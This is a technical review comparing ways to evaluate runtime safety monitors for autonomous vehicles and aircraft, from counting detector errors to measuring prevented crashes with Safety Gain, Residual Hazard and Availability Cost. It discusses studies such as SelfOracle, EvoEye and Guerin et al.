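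One definition was the g-mean, the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct outputs the monitor accepts. In the nine-image example, the g-mean is √(0.75 × 0.8), or 0.77, at a threshold of 0.55 and √(1 × 0.4), or 0.63, at a threshold of 0.3, so an engineer would choose 0.55. The other was the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. In 116 of 864 cases in early trials, the threshold chosen using F1 was useless because the monitor rejected every image. Dang and colleagues fixed this by repeating examples of errors or correct outputs, whichever were rarer, until the two were roughly balanced.

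Thresholds worked best when the tuning images included the threat that the monitor would face. Engineers rarely know that threat in advance, and Dang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies that assumed this knowledge may have overstated how well monitors would perform in use. Adding a broad collection of other threats to the tuning images did not help. When the threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary images alone, using the g-mean, worked best. It also gave a better balance than the common practice of setting the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct outputs.

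SMIRK's developers tuned its threshold with cylinders on the road and tested it with cubes and pyramids. This was a favourable case because all three shapes pose much the same kind of threat.

Dang and colleagues found that F1 led to monitors that missed fewer errors, while the g-mean led to monitors that rejected fewer good outputs. They say the choice between the two should depend on the system's objectives. Neither formula accounts for how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than to stop unnecessarily, so a supplier who knows nothing about the vehicle cannot set the threshold alone.

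### Reasons to test for both

Since 2025, researchers have defended OOD detection on grounds that Guérin and colleagues' experiments do not test. Hodge and colleagues point out that a safety case holds only within the operational design domain. Once the car leaves that domain, the safety argument no longer supports the detector's output, so engineers have good reason to want an alarm even if that output is correct.

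Hodge and colleagues also use "out-of-distribution" more broadly, to cover gaps in what the model has learned. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may have too few examples in the training images. The model may also fail to learn a sign that does appear in those images, because engineers tuned the training for the best overall score. The developers need more data for the rare sign, better training for the unlearned one, and a way to keep the car within its design domain for the Chinese one, but they could not work out which of these they need from an overall count of errors.

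*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of three monitors on software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angle against written limits. The OOD monitor compares four properties of the image, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The OMS monitor looks for unusual values inside the detector. The test used 2,212 simulated images, of which the detector got 20% wrong by a strict standard. The paper reports the results as Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost, which compare a system with and without its monitor. The results are converted below into shares of the images the detector got wrong and shares of those it got right.

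| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half the errors, far more than any one alone, which is why Dario and colleagues see them as complementary. But they also rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors. On these images, only the OMS monitor was much better than chance at finding errors. The ODD monitor's weak result isn't necessarily a fault, because it is meant to reject images from outside the permitted approach path even if the detector works correctly on them.

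The results changed when Dario and colleagues damaged the images. With the heaviest noise, the detector was wrong on 82% of them. The OOD monitor rejected them all, while the OMS monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise disrupted both the detector and the internal values the monitor relies on. In the heaviest fog, the OOD monitor rejected 96% of the wrong outputs but also 94% of the correct ones. Dario and colleagues accept this on the grounds that such conditions are rare, but they still conclude that monitors like these reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

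Papers can define the same term differently, so anyone comparing their results needs to check the definitions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) also reports "out-of-model-scope" detection for runways, with an AUROC of 0.96 on an artificial dataset. But it uses the term for images in which the network has found too few features relevant to its task, and these are not the same as images the network gets wrong.

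### Counting only the errors that affect driving

A detector can be wrong without endangering anyone, as in the example of the woman on the pavement 60 m away. Some researchers therefore keep the dataset but relabel it, so that a moment counts as needing an alarm only if the detector's error makes the car's planned path worse.

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applies this to the software that predicts where other road users will go. Suppose a man is standing at the kerb. The predictor generates several possible paths for him, and the planner gives each a score, which is higher when the outcome is worse for the car. A moment later, the monitor scores what the man actually did and compares the result with the predicted scores. If he steps into the road when nearly every predicted path had him standing still,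 the actual score is near the top of the range and the monitor raises an alarm. If he walks away from the road, the prediction was just as wrong, but the score is low and the monitor raises no alarm.

The method mathematically guarantees limits on the rates of false alarms and misses. Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as a real cost among the worst 5% of the costs the predictor considers possible. Suppose the predictor generates 59 independent paths, and the monitor raises an alarm only if the real cost is at least as high as all 59. A false alarm can happen only if none of the 59 falls in the worst 5%, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Engineers can therefore set the monitor without test data. However, the two guaranteed limits always add up to 100%, so a strict limit on one leaves almost no guarantee for the other.

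Farid and colleagues tested their monitor on 2,568 short stretches of driving. People had looked at plots of the predicted and real paths and marked the 3.5% of stretches in which a wrong prediction mattered. Their monitor's AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.864 for a time-to-collision rule and 0.693 for a monitor that reacted to any unlikely movement. On recordings of human drivers, none of which included a collision, their monitor raised an alarm in about 6% of cases, compared with 58.5% for the monitor that reacted to unlikely movements.

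At its best setting, the monitor missed 7.9% of the failures that mattered and raised an alarm in 8.4% of the other cases. Because the failures were rare, about seven in ten alarms were false. The guarantee also did not hold for the failures that people had marked. A version set to miss at most 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of these failures, because people's idea of a failure did not match "the worst 5% of costs". The best setting corresponded to roughly the worst 35% of costs. The planner's cost includes passenger comfort and progress towards the destination, so a high cost does not always mean danger.

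This monitor cannot help if the detector has missed the man altogether, because the planner then calculates no cost for him. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, extend the idea to missed objects. If the radar reports something where the camera reports empty road, their system builds a second version of the scene that includes the object. It then estimates

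Pr(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

where A is the risk to the planned path in the scene as the car perceives it, B is the risk in the alternative scene, and θ is the highest acceptable risk. The result is the chance that the plan is dangerous in the alternative scene when it looks safe in the perceived one. For a man in the car's path it would be high, and for a man behind the car it would be low. On 100 simulated failures, the method's F1 score was twice that of the best rival. It relies on at least one part of the perception system having found the man. If the camera and radar both miss him, he is in neither scene.

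### Scores weighted by danger

A tester can give each error a weight instead of sorting errors into relevant and irrelevant. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) first use speeds, distances and braking ability to work out which missed objects the car might hit. They then multiply the detector's score by a factor for the likely harm, from 0.9 for almost no effect to 0 for a probable death. In one street scene, a detector found five of nine objects and made no false detections, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. It missed a cyclist on a collision course, which Volk and colleagues had created by raising the speeds, so the detector's safety score was 0.

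*EPSM* multiplies two numbers for each object: how urgent it is to detect it, and how badly a collision would hurt someone. The urgency depends partly on the time-to-collision (TTC), through the formula

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

which gives about 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. In one simulated scene, the detector missed a vehicle approaching from the left at an intersection. Its F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93, while the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the two vehicles closed in.

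These scores measure a detector's performance. A tester could grade a monitor by dividing the total weight of the errors the monitor caught by the total weight of all the errors.

The weights include assumptions that a tester may not share. *EPSM* treats a pedestrian as fully urgent if the car is closer to her than the distance she would walk in 4 seconds, about 5 or 6 m at normal walking speed. That distance is zero for a pedestrian standing still at the kerb, even if she is about to step out. The severity formulas come from real accidents. With speed entered in km/h, they give a 30-year-old hit at 30 km/h a 28% chance of death or serious injury, but *EPSM* predicts no harm to a pedestrian when that chance is below 50%.

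One way to check a set of weights is to see whether better scores go with fewer crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) compares scores from a simple rule with collision rates in a simulator where the car acts on what it detects. Kaul and colleagues describe the rule as requiring the detector's box to cover the whole object as seen from the car. Few of the other scores have been checked this way.

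### What the weights leave out

Even well-chosen weights don't reflect what the car can still do after an alarm. A car at 30 km/h that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs almost 7 m to stop. If its detector misses an obstacle 5 m ahead, *EPSM*'s formula gives an urgency of nearly 1, so a monitor that catches the error gets almost full credit even though the car will still hit the obstacle. At 25 m, where an alarm would prevent the crash, the urgency is only 0.18. This weighting makes sense for grading a detector, since a late miss is worse than an early one, but it gives a monitor more credit when its alarm comes too late to prevent a crash.

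Most of the scores also treat each image separately. Kaul and colleagues found a case where the perception software reported a phantom object about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds, or 39 images in a row. An error count would be the same for 39 phantoms lasting one image each, but the tracking software would probably discard most of those, while a phantom lasting 19 seconds could stop the car. Volk and colleagues partly account for time by lowering the score the longer a detector takes to find an object that has come dangerously close. They add that their score covers only perception, and that prediction and planning are equally important.

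The count also leaves out the car's other safeguards. Suppose two monitors each catch half of the dangerous errors. One catches only errors that a separate radar brake would have dealt with anyway, so it prevents no crashes. The other catches exactly the errors that the radar brake misses, yet both monitors get the same score.

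## View two: ask whether it warns before the vehicle fails

A test that counts crashes instead of errors can distinguish those two monitors. If the radar brake is running during the test, a monitor gets no credit for warning of crashes that the brake prevents. On this view, the monitor should raise an alarm when the vehicle is about to collide, leave its lane or break another safety requirement, regardless of what happened inside the detector. It should warn in the seconds before the Waymo car hit the child in Santa Monica, even if the detector made no error, but not about the woman on the pavement 60 m away, because the car drives past her.

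A monitor can forecast failures without meeting this standard. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to forecast whether a camera-based driving model would fail within the next 2 seconds. They counted a failure whenever the model's steering or speed differed too much from a human driver's. The loosest thresholds were 10° and 5 km/h. The model often failed at intersections, partly because it wasn't given the route the driver meant to take. Going straight where the driver turned left need not endanger anyone, so the network was forecasting model errors, which don't always make the vehicle unsafe.

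### Counting back from the crash

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) worked with networks that steer a car directly from camera images. Nobody knows the correct steering angle for a new scene, so they counted only vehicle failures, namely collisions and departures from the road.

Stocco and colleagues' monitor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder like SMIRK's, but trained on whole camera images from normal driving. To set the alarm threshold, they fitted a probability distribution to the autoencoder's reconstruction errors in normal driving and chose the value that only a small share of those errors, such as 5%, should exceed. They averaged the error over several images so that a single unusual image would not set off an alarm.

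Three driving networks then drove around three tracks in a simulator made by the education company Udacity, at up to 30 mph. Some runs had normal conditions, and others had rain, snow, fog or changing daylight that came and went in a 60-second cycle. The simulator recorded 10 to 12 images a second. Suppose the car leaves the road at image 1,000. The labels are then as follows:

- Images 950 to 999 are the reaction period, a little over 4 seconds in which a driver or backup system could act. Alarms here do not count either way.
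- Images 920 to 949 are the anomalous window, about 3 seconds long. An alarm here is a hit, and no alarm is a miss.
- Images 890 to 919 are a normal window, as is each earlier block of 30. An alarm here is a false alarm.
- Images 1,001 to 1,060 are the healing period, when the car is getting back on the road. The test ignores them.

After a false alarm, the test also does not count any that directly follow it, because the safe reaction would already have started. If the car fails again so soon that the windows would overlap a healing period, the second failure has no anomalous window. This may be why the dataset contains 765 crashes and departures but the results cover only 526 anomalous windows.

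The best version of SelfOracle raised an alarm in 405 of those 526 windows, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 12% of the normal windows in altered conditions and 4.6% of those in normal conditions, although the paper's introduction gives the second figure as 1%. Only 28% of its alarms in altered conditions came in an anomalous window. With a stricter threshold, it caught 56% of the anomalous windows and raised false alarms in 5% of the normal windows in altered conditions. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares each image with the training images, caught 33% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. SelfOracle was a clear improvement in 2019, and researchers now use it as a baseline.

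Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle could predict failures up to 6 seconds ahead. They were surprised that its accuracy hardly fell when they lengthened the reaction period. They warn that this may be partly because conditions on the simulated tracks worsened gradually. An alarm 6 seconds before a crash may only have been a response to heavy rain, in which the car was likely to crash eventually.

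### A collision within three seconds

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, score the last seconds before the crash, which SelfOracle's test leaves out. They label each frame with the formula

y = 1 if 0 < t_col − t ≤ H, otherwise y = 0

where t is the time of the frame, t_col is the time of the first collision, and the horizon H is 3 seconds. A frame with y = 1 is unsafe. If a run has no collision, all its frames are safe. The aim is to catch as many unsafe frames as possible while raising an alarm on at most 5% of the safe ones, or 1% in a stricter version.

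The test runs Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the CARLA simulator. Apollo has to detect other vehicles from simulated sensor data, so the test includes its perception errors. There are two scenarios, both without pedestrians. In one, six vehicles cut in, overtake and brake around the car Apollo is driving on a highway. In the other, five vehicles turn and cross at an intersection.

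EvoEye's monitor, FusionMonitor, reads the messages that pass between Apollo's modules. These contain the obstacles Apollo has detected, the paths it predicts for them, its own planned path and its control commands. A small network turns the last ten frames of these messages into a risk score. Cheng and colleagues compared FusionMonitor with SelfOracle, a time-to-collision rule, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for the distances a car should keep. The table gives single-frame results at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

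| Monitor | Highway: recall | Highway: precision | Intersection: recall | Intersection: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23.1% | 12.9% | 21.6% | 32.5% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 15.9% | 26.9% | 37.0% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| FusionMonitor | 47.0% | 20.4% | 76.3% | 56.3% |

FusionMonitor beat the other three in both situations, but on the highway it missed more than half of the unsafe frames, and four out of five of its alarms were on safe frames. At the 1% target, its recall dropped to 17.6% on the highway and 54.3% at the intersection. The 5% target is loose for a car on the road, since it allows three minutes of alarms in every hour of safe driving.

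Cheng and colleagues also measured how many collisions each monitor detected. They counted a collision as detected if the monitor raised at least J alarms in a row in the last 3 seconds before it. With J = 1 and the 5% target, SelfOracle detected 97.3% of the highway collisions and FusionMonitor detected 81.3%. With J = 10, SelfOracle detected 12.0% and FusionMonitor 34.7%. At the intersection with J = 10, SelfOracle detected 44.2% and FusionMonitor 72.1%, while neither the time-to-collision rule nor RSS detected more than 1.1%.

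The figures for J = 1 are weak evidence of skill. The test data contain about 59 unsafe frames for each collision, so a monitor that raised alarms at random on 5% of frames would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of flagging at least one of them. Ten alarms in a row, which take about half a second, would almost never happen by chance. When ten in a row were required, FusionMonitor warned of about 9 of the 25 highway collisions.

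With J = 3, FusionMonitor warned of the collisions it detected an average of 2.3 seconds ahead on the highway and 2.5 seconds ahead at the intersection, compared with 1.1 and 1.7 seconds for SelfOracle. These averages leave out collisions that got no warning, and they cannot exceed 3 seconds because the test does not count earlier warnings as correct. In one case that Cheng and colleagues present as a success, an improved version of the monitor warned about 4 seconds before a highway collision, but under their labels the first second of that warning counts as a false alarm.

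The same alarm can therefore be right in one test and wrong in the other.

| Time before the crash | SelfOracle's test | EvoEye's test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | Not scored | Hit |
| 6 seconds | Hit | False alarm |
| 10 seconds | False alarm | False alarm |

Cheng and colleagues took their 3-second figure from research on seat belts that tighten just before a crash, and they say it does not guarantee enough time to intervene. How late an alarm can come and still be useful depends on the car's speed, its brakes and the road surface, and neither set of labels accounts for these.

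### Searching for the monitor's blind spots

EvoEye also includes a search for situations in which the monitor is wrong. After each simulated run, the search calculates the average gap between the monitor's risk score s, which lies between 0 and 1, and the label y:

f = (1/n) × Σ |s − y|

where n is the number of frames. To create a new run, the search picks an earlier one at random. It then either changes that run's speeds and positions slightly or draws new values from the whole range. Small changes are more likely where the monitor's errors are large or uneven and the search has tried few similar runs. After every ten new runs, it retrains the monitor on all the data collected so far.

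After five rounds, recall at the 5% target had risen from 47.0% to 53.9% on the highway and from 76.3% to 77.6% at the intersection. Choosing the new runs at random gave 51.2% and 74.5%, so more than half of the highway gain may have come from more data. The search helped more with collisions that the original monitor had failed to detect. On the highway, recall for the frames before those collisions rose from 25.3% to 39.8%. Random runs gave 28.5%, and AVFuzzer, a tool that searches for crashes whether or not the monitor predicts them, gave 31.1%.

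The formula for f weights all wrong frames equally. An average highway run has about 550 frames, so if the monitor gives a score of 0 throughout the 3 seconds before a collision, f is 59/550, or about 0.11. Three seconds of confident false alarms in a harmless run of the same length give the same value. A team that cares more about missed crashes would have to give them more weight.

### Forecasting the distance to a limit

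A label that records only whether a crash happened treats a pedestrian missed by 10 cm and one missed by 10 m in the same way. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, instead forecast a quantity taken from the safety requirement. One of their requirements is that an aircraft taxiing on a runway must stay within 5 m of the centreline. The quantity is

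y = |distance from the centreline| − 5 m

which is negative while the aircraft meets the requirement and zero or positive when it does not. The monitor receives the recent values of y, the recent outputs of the network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and facts such as the time of day and cloud cover. From these it forecasts y for each of the next 3 seconds, and it raises an alarm if the highest forecast is zero or more.

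The forecast assigns probabilities to a range of distances, so engineers can choose how cautious the monitor should be. If the aircraft is 4.2 m from the centreline, the median forecast of its greatest distance over the next 3 seconds might be 4.8 m, which gives y = −0.2 and no alarm. The 95th percentile, which the aircraft has only a 5% chance of exceeding, might be 5.4 m, giving y = 0.4 and an alarm.

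Sharifi and colleagues tried four forecasting networks on 1,996 simulated taxi runs and on 175 short stretches of lane keeping in the Udacity simulator. The table shows the results for the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which performed best overall.

| Requirement | Forecast used | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | Median | 99.3% | 98.5% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 92.4% | Nearly 100% |
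| Aircraft heading within 5° of the centreline | Median | 80.4% | 61.8% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 30.8% | 93.2% |
| Car within 5 m of the centreline | Median | 88.0% | 62.7% |
| | 99.5th percentile | 60.5% | 98.5% |

The excellent result for the aircraft's position is probably due partly to an easy test. In many runs, the aircraft followed an imaginary line more than 5 m from the real one and stayed on it. Once y is positive, the monitor only has to forecast that y will stay positive. The heading results are more typical of the false alarms that come with caution, since seven out of ten alarms at the 99.5th percentile were false. Sharifi and colleagues prioritise recall because they regard false alarms as an inconvenience that might delay a flight. But a car that brakes for no reason in traffic can cause a crash, as SMIRK's developers recognised.

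The 3-second horizon was chosen because it is roughly the shortest time in which a human can take over at 30 mph. Extending it to 12 seconds lowered recall for the aircraft's position with all four networks. A longer horizon also makes each forecast period more likely to contain a violation, so scores for different horizons are hard to compare.

The method needs a quantity that the vehicle can measure while it drives. Satellite positioning can supply the aircraft's distance from the centreline. For pedestrian braking, the natural quantity is the gap between car and pedestrian, which the car can measure only if one of its sensors has detected the pedestrian. FusionMonitor has a similar weakness, because a pedestrian Apollo never detects does not appear in the list of obstacles, the predicted paths or the plan. SelfOracle avoids this problem by working from the camera image, but a pedestrian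 on an otherwise ordinary street may hardly change its score.

### Checking a model's stated reasoning against its path

Some recent driving models produce a written reason along with each planned path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) studied one of these, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which plans 6.4 seconds ahead. They tested monitors that raise an alarm when the text and the path disagree, for example when the text describes a lane change but the path stays in the lane. A language model receives the text and a set of points along the path, with each point's distance from the centre of the lane. It rates how well the text matches the path from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 sets off the alarm.

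In this test, annotators labeled each path's safety by predicting whether it would create a hazard if the car followed it. They also checked whether the text described the scene correctly and proposed something safe and logical, and 100 of the 150 texts passed. The path contradicted the text in 26 of those 100 cases, and 7 of those 26 paths were labeled unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 paths that matched their text.

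With Claude Opus 5.5 as the language model, the monitor flagged 7 of the 9 unsafe paths and 18 of the 91 safe ones. SelfOracle flagged 3 unsafe and 16 safe paths, and a rule based on a 2-second following distance flagged 4 unsafe and 33 safe paths. Yu and colleagues also collected 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes. The Opus version flagged 7 of these, and SelfOracle flagged at most 2. With so few unsafe paths, one or two more detections would change the detection rates a lot.

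The main test also relied on human annotators to screen the text, which would have to be automated on the road. It left out cases whose text the annotators had rejected, including 8 of the 17 unsafe paths among the original 150 cases. Speed is another obstacle, because the planning model makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. One language model needed 3.75 seconds for a typical check. Another took about 0.1 seconds but flagged 38 of the 91 safe paths.

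Yu and colleagues scored recorded paths, and no alarm changed what the car did. They say their results therefore do not show whether acting on an alarm would make driving safer.

### Labels that depend on the outcome

Labelling by outcome brings the test much closer to the safety requirement than counting detector errors does, but it makes the labels depend partly on luck. Suppose the detector misses a man who steps into the road, and he jumps back just in time. There is no collision, so every frame is labelled safe and an alarm would count as false, even though the car would have hit him if he had stood still. Forecasting the distance to him would at least record how close the car came.

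Outcome labels also require crashes, which researchers get from simulators. A quarter of EvoEye's highway test runs and just over half of its intersection runs end in a collision. If collisions were rarer, as they are on real roads, a much smaller share of the alarms would be correct. The labels also depend on the simulated physics, since slightly stronger brakes can turn a collision into a near miss and its 59 unsafe frames into safe ones. Cheng and colleagues accept that simulators do not fully reproduce real sensors, vehicles or traffic, and they call for tests on real driving data.

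If an alarm makes the car brake and no collision follows, the formula labels those frames safe and counts the alarm as false, even if braking prevented a collision. Testers avoid this problem by running open-loop tests, in which alarms have no effect on the vehicle. SelfOracle, EvoEye and the forecasting method were all scored this way.

An open-loop test can show that FusionMonitor warned 2.3 seconds before a highway collision, but not whether braking at that moment would have prevented the collision, made it milder or caused another one with the vehicle behind. To find out, testers have to rerun the scene with the alarm triggering the brakes.

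## View three: compare the vehicle with and without the monitor

In *Dual Stress*, Chahine, Abanes and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with a simulated model car, half a metre long, that drives through crossing traffic at about 3 m/s. The car's controller plans by solving an optimisation problem 20 times a second, with constraints that require a safe distance from every other vehicle. The monitor calculates how much effort the controller needs to satisfy those constraints and raises an alarm when that passes a threshold. In 2,000 test runs, the car had 309 collisions that braking could still have prevented. In 85 of these, the monitor warned in time and none of 15 detectors based on distance or time-to-collision did. Chahine and colleagues reran those 85 scenes with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of the collisions. The simulator reproduces a run exactly,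 so the braking must have prevented them.

It is less clear whether the timing of the alarm helped. A car that stops early for any reason will often avoid vehicles crossing its path, and Chahine and colleagues say they have not yet run a control with the same braking at moments without an alarm. They also report no reruns of harmless scenes, although they tuned the threshold to allow an alarm in up to 10% of them. In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), braking on a monitor's alarms cut the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, but every scenario was dangerous, so it is unknown how much the braking would disrupt normal driving.

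On the third view, a monitor's value is the difference it makes to what happens on the road. A tester drives the same scenes, including harmless ones, with and without the monitor, and measures how many crashes it prevented and how much it hindered normal driving.

### Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, put this comparison into mathematical form. (Guerin also led the study in view one that separated unusual inputs from model errors.) They give every state z of the car and its surroundings two scores. The safety reward r_S(z) comes from the hazard analysis and is low when, for example, the car is hitting someone. The mission reward r_M(z) measures progress with the trip. Adding up the rewards of all the states that follow an input x_t, until the drive ends at time T, gives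 two returns:

R_S(x_t) = Σ r_S(z_k), for k = t+1 to T

R_M(x_t) = Σ r_M(z_k), for k = t+1 to T

The returns depend on what the car does, and so on which components it has. Guerin and colleagues compare three versions of the same car: one with the detector f alone, one with f and the monitor m, and one with a perfect detector f*. The three measures are differences between their returns:

Safety Gain: SG = E[R_S(f, m) − R_S(f)]

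Residual Hazard: RH = E[R_S(f*) − R_S(f, m)]

Availability Cost: AC = E[R_M(f) − R_M(f, m)]

E is the average over all situations in the operational design domain, weighted by how likely each one is. A good monitor has a high Safety Gain, a low Residual Hazard and a low Availability Cost.

Suppose a car makes 1,000 drives, and the safety return is −1 for a drive with a crash and 0 for any other. The car crashes 20 times with the detector alone, 8 times with the monitor, and never with a perfect detector. The Safety Gain is then 0.012 and the Residual Hazard 0.008. If the mission return is the share of each drive that the car completes, and adding the monitor lowers the average from 0.98 to 0.90, the Availability Cost is 0.08.

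When Safety Gain and Residual Hazard are added together, the return of the monitored car cancels out:

SG + RH = E[R_S(f*) − R_S(f)]

The right-hand side is the hazard of the unmonitored car, 0.020 in the example. The monitor does not affect this total, only how much of it remains. A large Safety Gain can therefore result from a bad detector, which leaves more crashes to prevent. Dividing the Safety Gain by the total corrects for this by giving the share of the hazard that the monitor removed, 60% in the example.

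The collision in Santa Monica suggests that a car can crash even when its detector works, since by Waymo's account the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge. Guerin and colleagues assume that the car behaves perfectly whenever its detector does, so their measures leave out such crashes. Suppose that 3 of the 20 crashes in the example would have happened even with a perfect detector. The total hazard would then be 0.017 and the Residual Hazard 0.005, although the monitored car would still crash 8 times. A developer who reports Residual Hazard should also give the number of remaining crashes.

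None of the three measures can be calculated exactly. Nobody can predict everything that would follow from one camera image, and nobody has a complete description of the design domain or of the perfect detector. Guerin and colleagues therefore replace the average over the domain with an average over n labelled examples, and the true returns with estimates. Safety Gain, for instance, becomes

SG ≈ (1/n) × Σ [R̂_S(f, m)(x_i) − R̂_S(f)(x_i)]

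where R̂_S is the estimated safety return and x_i is one of the examples. The tester has to choose the examples and a way to estimate the returns. In a simulator, the tester can let the drive continue and see what happens. With a set of photographs, the tester has to assume what would have happened.

### Recall as a special case

The simplest assumption is that all model errors are equally harmful. The safety return is then 0 when the detector is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, and 1 otherwise. The mission return is 0 when the detector is right and the monitor rejects its output, and 1 otherwise.

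If detector errors are the moments that need an alarm, these rules give a Safety Gain of 90/10,000, or 0.009, for the first section's invented tally of 10,000 moments. The ten misses give a Residual Hazard of 0.001, and the 198 false alarms give an Availability Cost of 0.0198. The detector was wrong in 1% of the moments, so dividing the Safety Gain by 0.01 gives the recall, 90%. Dividing the Residual Hazard by 0.01 gives the share of errors that the monitor missed, 10%. Dividing the Availability Cost by 0.99, the share of moments when the detector was right, gives the false positive rate, 2%.

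Anyone who reports recall and a false positive rate as evidence of safety is therefore assuming, usually without saying so, that errors are equally harmful. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a network that reads road signs. Mistaking a 30 limit for a 20 limit is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 limit, but both count as one error.

The first of their three experiments used this special case. They altered the brightness of 10,000 small photographs and tested two monitors on a network that sorts such photographs into ten categories. One monitor looked for unusual values inside the network itself, and the other looked for them inside a separate autoencoder. The monitors' scores, measured against the network's errors, were as follows.

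| Monitor reads | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 |
| An autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 |

The network was wrong on about 32% of the images, so a Safety Gain of 0.074 means that the monitor that reads the network rejected 23% of the wrong outputs. It also rejected 23% of the correct ones, which is no better than rejecting images at random. Under these rules, an alarm can never reduce safety, so even random alarms produce a positive Safety Gain. The autoencoder monitor did a little better than chance, rejecting 57% of the wrong outputs and 45% of the correct ones. When Guerin and colleagues scored the monitors on finding altered images instead of errors, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain than the other monitor.

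### The pedestrian experiment

Their second experiment is closer to the town car. In the CARLA simulator, a car drives along a city road until a pedestrian suddenly steps out from between parked cars. A YOLOv5 detector looks for pedestrians, and an emergency brake stops the car when a detected box overlaps a fixed region in front of the car.

The monitor has two parts, and an alarm from either one stops the car. The first part raises an alarm when the contrast of the camera image falls too low, as it might in fog or with a blurred lens. The second checks whether boxes change plausibly from one image to the next, so it raises an alarm when a box suddenly appears in front of the car.

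Guerin and colleagues ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, with 12 kinds of image fault, such as smoke, sun flare, rain and missing blocks of pixels. Most of the faults were tested at several strengths. They scored the runs in two ways. The first counts model errors, which are frames where the detector missed an object or reported one that was not there. The second counts accidents. It gives a safety reward of −1 for each frame in which the car is hitting the pedestrian and a mission reward of 1 for each frame in which the car is moving.

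| Scored on | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor is useful for detecting model errors. It caught about 76% of the frames with an error and raised a false alarm on about 9% of the others. It also prevented half of the crashes, but it cut driving by 80%. The crash figures are consistent with eight crashes in 53 runs without the monitor and four with it, so one crash more or less would have changed the Safety Gain by a quarter.

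Part of the difference comes from errors that had no effect on the car. The emergency brake ignores boxes outside the region in front of the car, so a mistake elsewhere in the image doesn't affect braking. The score on model errors still rises when the monitor catches such a mistake.

Most of the difference in availability comes from counting frames instead of drives. The monitor raised an alarm on about a quarter of all frames, and three quarters of those alarms counted as successes because the detector had made some error. When the alarms control the brake, each one stops the car, whether or not the error mattered. If the monitor raises a single alarm in a run, at frame 44 of 220, its alarm rate is below 0.5%, but if that alarm ends the drive, the car misses the remaining 80% of the run.

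Other researchers have also found that tests without a vehicle can give overly optimistic results. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which tests in simulation revealed several safety violations that tests on recorded data had missed.

### How far the accident score depends on its assumptions

In these runs, an alarm ended the drive, because Guerin and colleagues assume that the car earns no more mission reward once the emergency brake is triggered. A real car would usually drive on when the alarm cleared. If it stopped for 20 frames each time, it would lose 9% of a 220-frame drive per alarm, so the figure of 0.800 is close to a worst case for the same alarms.

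The same assumption also overstates the monitor's safety benefit. Suppose rain triggers an alarm and the car stops for good at frame 44. It cannot hit a pedestrian who steps out at frame 150, so the monitor is credited with preventing that crash even though the alarm had nothing to do with him. If the car had been able to drive on, it might still have hit him. A monitor that stopped the car in the first frame of every run would remove all of the hazard, but the car would never drive, so Safety Gain means little without Availability Cost.

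Guerin and colleagues also assume that the car stops instantly, between one frame and the next. With real brakes, some alarms that prevented a crash in the simulator would have come too late. But the unmonitored car would also have crashed more often, because its braking in response to the detector is instant in the simulator too. The published figures do not show whether real brakes would raise or lower Safety Gain.

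The experiment also simplifies real driving in two important ways. It counts only a collision with the pedestrian as harm, so a rear-end crash caused by needless braking would not have counted against the monitor. And a pedestrian steps out in every run, usually while the camera image is faulty. The formulas weight each situation by how likely it is, whereas the experiment weights all 53 runs equally. Guerin and colleagues say that they assume their test data are representative, and that a real evaluation would have to justify that assumption.

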